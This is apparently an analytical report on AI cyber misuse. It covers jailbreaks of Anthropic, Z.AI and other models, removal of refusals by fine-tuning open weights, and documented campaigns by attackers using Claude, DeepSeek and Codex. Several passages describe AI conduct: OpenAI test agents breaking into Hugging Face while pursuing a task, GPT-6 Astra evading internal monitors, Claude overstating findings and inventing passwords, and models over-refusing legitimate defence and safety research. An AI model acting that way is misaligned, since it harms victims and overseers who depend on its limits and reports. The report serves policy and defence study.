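The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's case, mostly from unnamed officials. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. They also accused Anthropic of dismissing the government's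 first warnings. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic publicly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

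After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published its own findings. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic had mentioned only that the model identified flaws. To support its claim that other public models could do as much, the company reported that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

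Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its account is specific enough for others to check by repeating the tests. The officials' claim that the workaround unlocked everything was far more serious and came without comparable evidence. The public evidence from both sides better supports a minor bypass, though the government may have had evidence that it did not release.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of US defenders and infrastructure providers. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that the group included more than 100 companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government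 had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, so the episode continued to affect lawful users after the models came back.

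The suspension affected users differently. Fable 5's customers lost its help with programming, research and other ordinary work for 19 days, but they lost little help with cybersecurity, because Opus 4.8 already answered most of those requests and remained available. The defenders who used Mythos 5 lost the abilities they had joined the scheme to get. US organisations approved by the government regained them after two weeks, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of June.

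Whether attackers lost anything depends on which account is correct. If the workaround gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, the order took away abilities that no open-weight model matched until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out months later. If Anthropic is right, attackers could have done the same work with any of the other models it tested. Either way, the order took effect for every customer worldwide almost at once, which would be impossible for weights that people have already downloaded.

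### When safeguards block defenders

The main criticism of these safeguards is that they obstruct people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic has said that many Fable 5 users complained of overly broad restrictions.

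Safeguards that block security research can leave real flaws unrepaired. In an early research campaign, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. A researcher using a heavily restricted model for the same task might have made no progress. Attackers can use open-weight models that refuse very little, so strict safeguards may hinder defenders more than attackers.

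The companies reply that looser safeguards would give attackers the same help, so they keep the public model strict and offer less restricted access to defenders they have vetted. This works reasonably well for a security company that can apply in advance and wait, but less well for an organisation that discovers it needs help only when an attacker is already in its network.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, whose website distributes open-weight models, needed to work out what an intruder had done in the company's systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack material, so the staff used GLM-5.2, which they hosted themselves.

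Evidence from an intrusion can contain the same commands and malicious code as a request to carry one out, so a classifier that judges the text may mistake an investigator for an attacker and block the request. Yet Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow. By that standard, a provider that blocks this work, even out of caution, has made an error.

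The intruder was an AI system that OpenAI was testing, not a customer misusing a commercial service. According to Riley, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue describes the attack as "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

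Checks on customers could not have prevented this intrusion, because there was no malicious customer to identify or ban. The relevant safeguards were those around OpenAI's own testing. For GPT-6 Astra, the company reports stricter isolation and monitoring of everything its agents do internally, including the reasoning they write down. It also monitors customers' agents for signs that they are exceeding their instructions. But Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors in adversarial tests, so OpenAI can't rely on monitoring alone to contain a capable agent.

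Hugging Face benefited from using an open-weight model without strong safeguards. Staff could examine the evidence without asking a provider for permission or sending sensitive records to another company. They probably gave up little capability, since GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the leading closed models on short cyber tasks, although those tests did not measure incident response. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the skill and hardware to run a large model. A hospital or small business under attack would more likely depend on a hosting company, or on a commercial service that might refuse to help.

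## How far do jailbreaks and fine-tuning lower the barriers?

An attacker can get help from a model that never refused such requests, one that refuses until it is jailbroken, or one whose weights someone has changed so that it no longer refuses. The first kind presents no barrier unless its host adds one. Jailbreaks work through the wording of requests, so they threaten guarded models as well as open-weight ones, but a company that runs its own model can respond to them. Changing the weights requires a copy of them or a service that will make the change, and the developer can't reverse it in copies that other people hold.

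### Models that never refuse

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks in December 2026. Martin reports that AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify the model. AISI used the model through an API, so any checks by the company running that API also failed to stop the work. However, the targets were simulated networks, and a model that helps attack those might still refuse an openly criminal request.

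CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much this distinction can matter. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 publicly available jailbreaks it had tried. In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks, with up to 300 messages for each, and never refused to continue.

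GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on how dangerous the work is. Help with building an exploit is at least as useful to an attacker as most of the help the model refused to give. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with offensive work unless the request is overtly malicious.

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model attempted every offensive cyber task SaferAI set, and every biology task that had both peaceful and harmful uses. This agrees with CAISI's results on exploit tests but not on the 30 malicious requests. The most likely reason is that benchmark tasks seldom mention a criminal purpose.

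Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. This is outside evidence that Anthropic's safeguards resist plain requests. It is also another case of safeguards obstructing legitimate work, since SaferAI was doing safety research.

| Tester | Model | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Occasional |
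| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | None |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests | Most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Ten exploit-building tasks | None |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber tasks | None |
| SaferAI | Claude Opus 4.7 | Offensive cyber tasks | Too many to finish the test |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multistage attack scenarios | None |

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI says it protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.AI can screen and monitor on its own service, but other hosts and people who run the model themselves can leave those systems out. Even on Z.AI's service, the screening and monitoring did not stop Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

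Hosts can also add their own protection. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A tool like this could help a host block attackers, but someone self-hosting a model for an attack has no reason to install it.

### Grading a jailbreak

Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they help an attacker. One might only get a model to explain a flaw that textbooks already cover, while another might unlock everything the model can do. When Fable 5 returned to general use in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms.

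The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target and task it works on |
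| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain it |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is at level 0, however broad or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score. If a model writes ten exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

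If there is some capability gain, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the provider could not quickly block the jailbreak.

Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

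In the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that other public models could do the same work, which implies a capability gain of about zero on this scale. US officials claimed that the workaround unlocked everything, which implies high scores for both capability gain and breadth. A common scale would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the workaround could do.

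A jailbreak can also become less severe even if no one fixes it. In June 2026, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's ability to attack small company networks would have given attackers a large gain in capability. By December, the gain would have been much smaller, because anyone could get similar ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The draft scale is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but it also suits Anthropic, because failures of Anthropic's own safeguards count as less serious whenever a rival releases a stronger model with weak safeguards. Grading jailbreaks one at a time may also understate the harm from many small ones, although the draft allows a higher level for jailbreaks that are worse in combination.

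### Closing a hole after finding it

A company that runs its own model can block a known jailbreak because every later attempt passes through its systems. It can train a classifier to recognise the technique and turn the classifier on for all customers at once, without retraining the model. Anthropic did this after Amazon's report.

If a classifier stopped 99% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But each blocked attempt gives the provider another reason to look at the account, and one success may produce only one answer. A long attack needs many answers, so the jailbreak would have to keep working.

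The provider also has to learn about a jailbreak before it can block it. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but criminals who find one have a strong incentive to keep it secret. Some jailbreaks may take a long time to block even after the provider knows about them. Anthropic's draft gives the example of one that exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

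Some closed models are not well protected. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks across xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two companies can change their safeguards in response, but until they do, an attacker may get a great deal of help from these nominally guarded models.

The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much they help attackers, because a model can comply and still give a bad answer. CAISI therefore also checked how much relevant detail GLM-5.2's answers contained. Even the most effective public jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed. Counting only refusals would have made the jailbreak look more useful than it was.

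When someone finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model, its developer can fix the next version and any copy it hosts. Other people's copies will still have the weakness, and those people can keep using the old version as long as it meets their needs.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In work for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

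*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives separate results for three approaches that Anthropic tried 50 times each. One that relied only on the wording of the request succeeded in 64% of tests. Another, which required a kind of control that Claude's API does not give users, succeeded in 92%, and changing the weights succeeded every time.

Vonk's account complicates the comparison with Claude because only one of the three approaches tested Claude's trained refusals. Claude refused when Anthropic tried the approach based on wording, and the other two were impossible through its API. Limits on access are a real advantage of a guarded service, but only the 64% result shows that GLM-5.3 is easier to persuade.

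That difference is too large to be due to chance. With 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% result is about 49% to 77%. If Anthropic also made 50 attempts on Claude and all of them failed, the interval for Claude would be 0% to about 7%. But the comparison covers only one simple approach, and a determined attacker would try others.

Anthropic also competes with Z.AI. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival to Anthropic's models, that Anthropic does not release its own weights, and that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic chose which attacks to try, and it could have prepared its own models for similar attacks.

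Outside tests mostly support the claim that Claude is harder to misuse. Examples include SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 and CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic reported. However, Amazon's workaround showed that Fable 5's safeguards had gaps.

CAISI tested a related weakness called agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides text in an email, document or calendar entry to make someone else's agent follow the attacker's instructions. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This is independent evidence that closed US models are harder to manipulate, although resisting hijacking is different from refusing a malicious user.

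### Why refusals are reversible

A model learns to refuse during training, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can alter them and test the result as often as they like without a provider noticing. A customer of a guarded service can normally change only what they send to the model.

In Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.3 at first refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic changed the model's weights, the model refused 2–12%. Its score on science questions did not fall, so the change seems to have done little damage to its general ability. That score is only indirect evidence about hacking ability, though, because a model could keep its factual knowledge and still become worse at long technical tasks.

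Vonk reports that the computing needed to remove refusals cost about $4,400, and that Anthropic estimates it would cost an experienced team about $1,200. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, so removing refusals would be a small part of a similar project's budget. Most attackers would not have to pay this cost, because other people put modified copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

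An attacker who downloads a modified copy of an open-weight model still has to pay for hardware to run it or find a host that offers it, and the modification doesn't make a long attack any easier.

Casper and colleagues write that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers are researching ways to train models that resist such changes, but Casper and colleagues think these methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning laborious.

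Making refusals much harder to remove might still protect very little. If removing them cost 20 times as much, Anthropic's experiment would have cost $88,000. That would deter many individuals, but if one well-funded group paid and published the modified model, everyone else could use it for free. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore helps most if nobody who can afford the removal is willing to share the result, or if it delays the first modified copy long enough to be useful.

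Most official evaluations do not measure what an altered model can do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. To know the risk of releasing weights, a developer also has to test altered versions, since some users will make them.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

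OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. To estimate the worst an attacker could do with the weights, the company removed the refusals from a private copy of the larger model and trained it to be as good at hacking as possible. The altered model almost never refused requests, but it was only slightly better at hacking than the original. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level for cybersecurity.

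These results differ because removing refusals exposes abilities that a model already has, whereas adding skill means teaching it something new. A model that knows how to write an exploit but refuses needs only a change in behaviour. Teaching a model to write one requires suitable tasks, a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a model with enough general ability in programming and planning to use what it learns.

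OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, but it also knew the model better than any outsider and had far more computing power than most attackers. Its failure to add much skill was therefore fairly strong evidence that others could not have added much at the time either. The test could not show how well later training methods would work, or how much a more capable model would gain from the same training.

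Similarly, the extra training of OpenAI's specialised cyber models has mainly made them refuse fewer requests, although GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on long tasks suggests that a leading developer can also add some skill.

The greatest change since 2025 is that open-weight models have become more capable, so removing their refusals is now much more useful to an attacker, even if fine-tuning has become no better at adding skill. Removing the refusals from gpt-oss produced a model weaker than o3, while GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

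The reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore does not apply to newer models. Removing refusals makes little difference when an open-weight model is weak at hacking, but a strong model's refusals may be the only protection that came with its weights, and they are easy to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse AISI's tasks, so an attacker with similar requests would not need to alter it.

### Fine-tuning through an API

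Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples of the desired behaviour, the company trains a private version of the model, and the customer uses that version through the API. This gives customers some of the influence they would have over a model they could download.

Commercial fine-tuning services can weaken a closed model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that elicited harmful behaviour by modifying models did so through fine-tuning APIs. As with open-weight models, a closed model's trained refusals can therefore be removed if the provider sells fine-tuning access.

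The provider still controls the process. It can inspect the examples before training and reject those that seem intended to teach misuse. It can also test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests before the customer uses it, run the usual classifiers on every request, and delete the model if a problem appears later. None of this is possible when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own hardware.

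Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken safeguards, so inspecting the training data is not enough. A business that trains a model on ordinary customer-service records might unintentionally make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Testing the fine-tuned model can catch this, but only for the kinds of request that the test includes.

A provider can limit the damage from fine-tuning by keeping its classifiers separate from the model that customers alter. If fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, the classifiers will work as before. A provider that relied mainly on trained refusals would lose more of its protection.

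Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for customers can make the same checks. Their refusals matter less, because a rejected customer can download the original weights and fine-tune them elsewhere. The checks would mainly stop people who lack the skill or hardware to do so.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since users can remove refusals, some developers try to keep models from learning dangerous skills by filtering out training data that would teach those skills. An attacker would then have to add the skills, which the gpt-oss study suggests is much harder than removing refusals.

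The evidence for filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and they conclude that leaving out whole fields of science or engineering can give fairly durable protection. Filtering out narrower scientific topics, or examples of general behaviour such as toxic language, has worked less well. They also report that one attempt was ineffective on gpt-oss.

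In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Hacking knowledge is particularly hard to filter out of training data because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming and defensive security. A developer could delete finished exploits but keep material on how memory works, how programs fail and how to repair them. A capable model might then work out some of the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues list both this overlap and the possibility that dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data as unsolved problems.

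Moonshot has published one of the few direct measurements of how filtering affects a leading open-weight model. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal exploit test, while a version trained without the filter scored 90.5%. Comparing two versions of the same model is a good way to isolate the effect of filtering, but outsiders cannot check the result without the unfiltered version and the test.

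The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still succeeded on 81% of the test. The practical effect depends on why the model failed. If failures were random and independent between attempts, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time with the filtered model and 99% with the unfiltered one. If the filter removed knowledge that certain exploits require, repeated attempts at those exploits would fail.

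A small drop in the success rate for single exploits could also have a larger effect on an attack that needs several. If an attack required three exploits and the model had one independent attempt at each, the filtered version would complete all three 53% of the time and the unfiltered version 74%. These figures assume that the model would succeed against a typical target as often as it did in the tests, but real targets may differ.

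Whatever Moonshot removed, the model's cyber ability did not stay low, since the released version performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests. The filtering left most of the danger of attacks on small company networks in place.

The filter may still have had an effect outside Moonshot's own test, because AISI did not test the unfiltered version, which might have completed more attacks. An independent test of both versions on exploit building and long attacks would show how much protection the filter adds in each case.

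These results also don't show how durable the protection is. Someone with the weights could try to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out. OpenAI's difficulty with gpt-oss suggests that this would take more work than removing refusals. But gpt-oss started from a much lower level, while Kimi K3.1 Pro already has most of the skill and may need only a little more training to recover the rest. If one group succeeded and published the new weights, other attackers would not have to repeat the work.

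## What have attackers used, and what happened?

The attackers on public record have mostly used ordinary commercial services, especially Anthropic's Claude, and few seem to have needed altered weights. Several got into many organisations before anyone cut off their access. Open-weight models appear in fewer cases, and none of the cases below is confirmed to involve self-hosting. But investigators are least likely to discover self-hosted use, so the public record is a poor guide to what attackers in general prefer.

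Four campaigns have enough published detail to compare. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored group that used Claude. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a lone operator who used DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) covers an analysis by the research group OALABS. The most recent account, CloudSEK's *React2Keys* (30 November 2026), describes the large-scale theft of passwords and access keys.

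| Campaign | Model and access | People's share of the work | Outcome | How it came to light | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group (Anthropic) | Claude, guarded service | 10–20%, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic |
| Lone operator, autonomous part (Unit 42) | DeepSeek, through its developer's API | One recovered instruction | No intrusions | The agent exposed the operator's files | DeepSeek |
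| Lone operator, manual part (Unit 42) | Possibly OpenAI's Codex | Most of it | Data taken from three organisations, commands run on 11 systems | As above | OpenAI, if Codex was involved |
| Novice (OALABS) | Claude and OpenAI models, guarded services | Short, vague instructions | At least 14 companies breached | Logs left on a hacked server | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Key thefts (CloudSEK) | Claude through stolen logins, other models unconfirmed | Small, but not measured | Over 400 organisations affected | CloudSEK got into the attacker's infrastructure | Anthropic and the owners of the stolen logins, for Claude only |

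### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations. The company attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but gave no exact number.

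The group had built a scaffold that divided each attack into smaller jobs and gave them to several copies of the model. People chose the targets and made the main decisions: whether to move from looking at a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

Two examples in the report show how the working time was divided between Claude and its human operators. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time. These percentages exclude building the scaffold, which may have taken skilled people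 weeks. Time is also an imperfect measure of what people contributed, because a few minutes of judgement can matter more than hours of searching.

The model also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the group had to check every result it wanted to rely on. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Researchers have since measured the same over-optimism in agents that check their own steps.

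To get Claude's help, the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then some intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans ended the group's use of Claude but did not undo the earlier intrusions. There is evidence that the group passed its access to some networks to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

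Outside researchers were sceptical of the report. It names no victims and contains no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks, so nobody outside the investigation could check it. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic partly agrees with him, since it reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools.

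The 80–90% figure also deserves some doubt. Anthropic says the pace, several actions per second at times, proves that the model was working autonomously. It does prove that nobody was typing each command, but ordinary scripts also run at that speed, so pace alone can't show how much of the useful thinking came from the model. Anthropic also has a product to sell, and its report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

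Tentler's objection looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because investigators with no connection to Anthropic have since recovered logs of commercial agents doing most of the technical work in real intrusions. These logs make the general picture credible, though Anthropic is still the only source for the exact percentage.

### The DeepSeek agent that broke into nothing

Unit 42 reports that an opportunistic attacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai tried to break into more than 460 targets. In some campaigns, an agent running on DeepSeek received a task and then worked alone. In others, the attacker found and attacked the targets by hand, using conventional methods.

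Unit 42 found that the operator's autonomous campaigns did not fully compromise any of their intended targets. All the confirmed breaches came from manual work, in which the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. That is about 3% of the known targets. The true number may be higher, because the operator had deleted one list of targets before Unit 42 could read it. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, conflates the autonomous campaigns with the manual work. It says the operator used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems.

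The agent failed even though it kept looking for new targets. In a session from 7 May 2026, it started with a program that had 84 installations exposed to the internet and found one running a vulnerable version. When its attack failed, it judged the program a poor target and compared how many installations ten other kinds of software had. It chose one with about 25,000 installations in China, sampled roughly 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attacks on those three also failed, and it found no way into any of more than 50 others. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the first one.

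The agent dropped its original plan and chose another, which is a better recovery from failure than most of the agents managed in Lohrasbi and colleagues' tests. Unit 42 thinks it came close to succeeding and attributes the failures to how the targets were set up. The session is too short to show how good the model was at the final step. The agent attacked only about four systems running vulnerable versions, and four independent failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 60%. The result of the whole session matters more to an opportunist, though, and the agent searched through many systems without getting into any of them.

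Although DeepSeek publishes its weights, the agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's API rather than to a downloaded copy of the model, according to Unit 42. DeepSeek could therefore have stopped the agent, but Unit 42 reports no sign that it tried. The case is evidence about a host with weak controls, because a closed model with equally weak controls would have worked just as well for the operator.

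The agent then exposed the operation by making the operator's entire working folder public, including access keys, target lists and the agent's own logs. It did this while sharing files in response to a message from the operator. The operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying some folders after use, and a person doing the same job by hand would probably have shared one file from a separate folder. Autonomy carries a risk for the attacker because agents that make many small decisions without supervision can make this kind of mistake at any point.

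### Did refusals push the operator to DeepSeek?

The same operator had tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 contacted the company, further attempts had led OpenAI's systems to flag and disable an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Outside reports of a guarded service cutting off an attacker without a tip from investigators are rare, though this one relies on OpenAI's own confirmation.

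Unit 42 says only that the refusals "likely" made the operator switch to DeepSeek, though many retellings state this as fact. Nothing Unit 42 recovered contains the operator's reasons, and there are other good reasons to choose DeepSeek. The operator already used it in a separate project that sorts news about software flaws, it is very cheap, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its models in China. The operator also hardly tried Claude. The history holds ten entries over three sessions, nearly all of them checks that the connection worked, so the operator may never have asked Claude for an attack that it could refuse.

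The open-weight agent contributed to none of the successful breaches, but a guarded service, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, may have contributed to some. The operator had given Codex access to the folders used for developing exploits. Unit 42 can't tell what Codex did there because no conversations survive, but it calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable".

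### A novice with two commercial agents

The case OALABS reported is the clearest example of an unskilled person carrying out successful attacks. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one man used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security quotes them as saying that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude "fill in the gaps", which included researching the target, finding possible flaws, writing the exploit and collecting passwords.

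BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that his instructions were full of typos and that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. He ran the agents on servers he had broken into, and the owner of one server contacted OALABS. The agents made up for his lack of technical skill, but he could be identified from the logs because he had asked one of the agents to edit his CV.

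Safeguards hardly slowed him down. OALABS counted ten policy warnings, nine from Claude and one from Codex, or fewer than one for every 100 sessions. The researchers also got several warnings from Claude while building a tool to analyse the logs.

The attacker used older models without the blocking classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026, so the case doesn't show how he would have done against them. The published figures also don't include how many companies he failed to get into. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts would suggest very capable agents, while 14 in 2,000 would suggest that he found a few badly protected companies. Either way, the victims lost data to someone who apparently couldn't have done the work himself. That makes this a stronger case of marginal risk than the espionage campaign, whose operators already had plenty of skill.

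Other attackers have done more damage with the same kind of access. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes a Gambit Security investigation, which found that a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit says the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* reported a Claude-assisted theft from four Ukrainian organisations. Reports of successful attacks using Claude were therefore still appearing months after Anthropic tightened its controls, though such reports often concern attacks that began much earlier.

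### Stolen keys and stolen models

The campaign that CloudSEK calls React2Keys reached far more organisations than the others. The attacker's software looked for newly launched websites with a flaw that had been public since December 2025 and copied any passwords and access keys it found. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, associated with more than 400 organisations. The 19,000 victims are evidently servers, as Nexo Causal's *Campanha React2Keys usa IA para roubar credenciais de 400 organizações* (2026) describes them. The recovered records cover only ten days, from 9 to 19 November.

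Accounts of the AI involved differ slightly. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reports that CloudSEK identified six AI tools, each with its own role. Nexo Causal reports that the research doesn't specify which models the attacker used or what AI did at each stage. Both could be right about the models, because many programming assistants let the user choose among models from several developers, so identifying the tool doesn't identify the model. OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), another AI-generated summary, also names the assistant that Russian-speaking attackers used but not the model behind it.

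It is reasonably certain that the attacker used Claude through a guarded service. According to IntelFusions, the attacker stole victims' logins for Claude Code and ran the model at the victims' expense. The attacker also tested stolen keys with about ten AI providers, which shows an interest in many models but not that the attacker used each of them. There is no comparable evidence that the attacker used any open-weight model.

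It is also unclear how much of the campaign depended on AI. CloudSEK calls the operation fully automated, but a program that tries one known flaw on every new website doesn't need a language model at each step. The models may have helped mainly by writing and adapting the software quickly, or by sorting the data it collected. If so, cutting off the attacker's AI accounts in mid-November would have slowed development of the software without stopping the thefts already under way.

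iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a similar campaign, called Bissa, with more than 900 successful exploits. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the operator used Claude to understand the scanning software, fix problems with it and decide which of the stolen access was most valuable. Check Point found no documented jailbreak. Much of what Claude did was everyday programming, and the code alone gives a model little reason to refuse.

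Bissa's operator also collected keys to AI services. Check Point expects attackers to use such keys so that their activity appears under the real customer's name. This weakens guarded services' checks, because a stolen login can come with a real customer's identity, payment record and history of harmless use. If the provider closes the account, the victim loses access and the attacker switches to another stolen key. A self-hosted model would cost the attacker more than a stolen account and might be less capable.

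### Which models do attackers choose?

Attackers with a choice of models often use several. The security company CrowdStrike studied four groups that were active between May and August 2026, one working in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some versions of DeepSeek. All four got round the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised testing.

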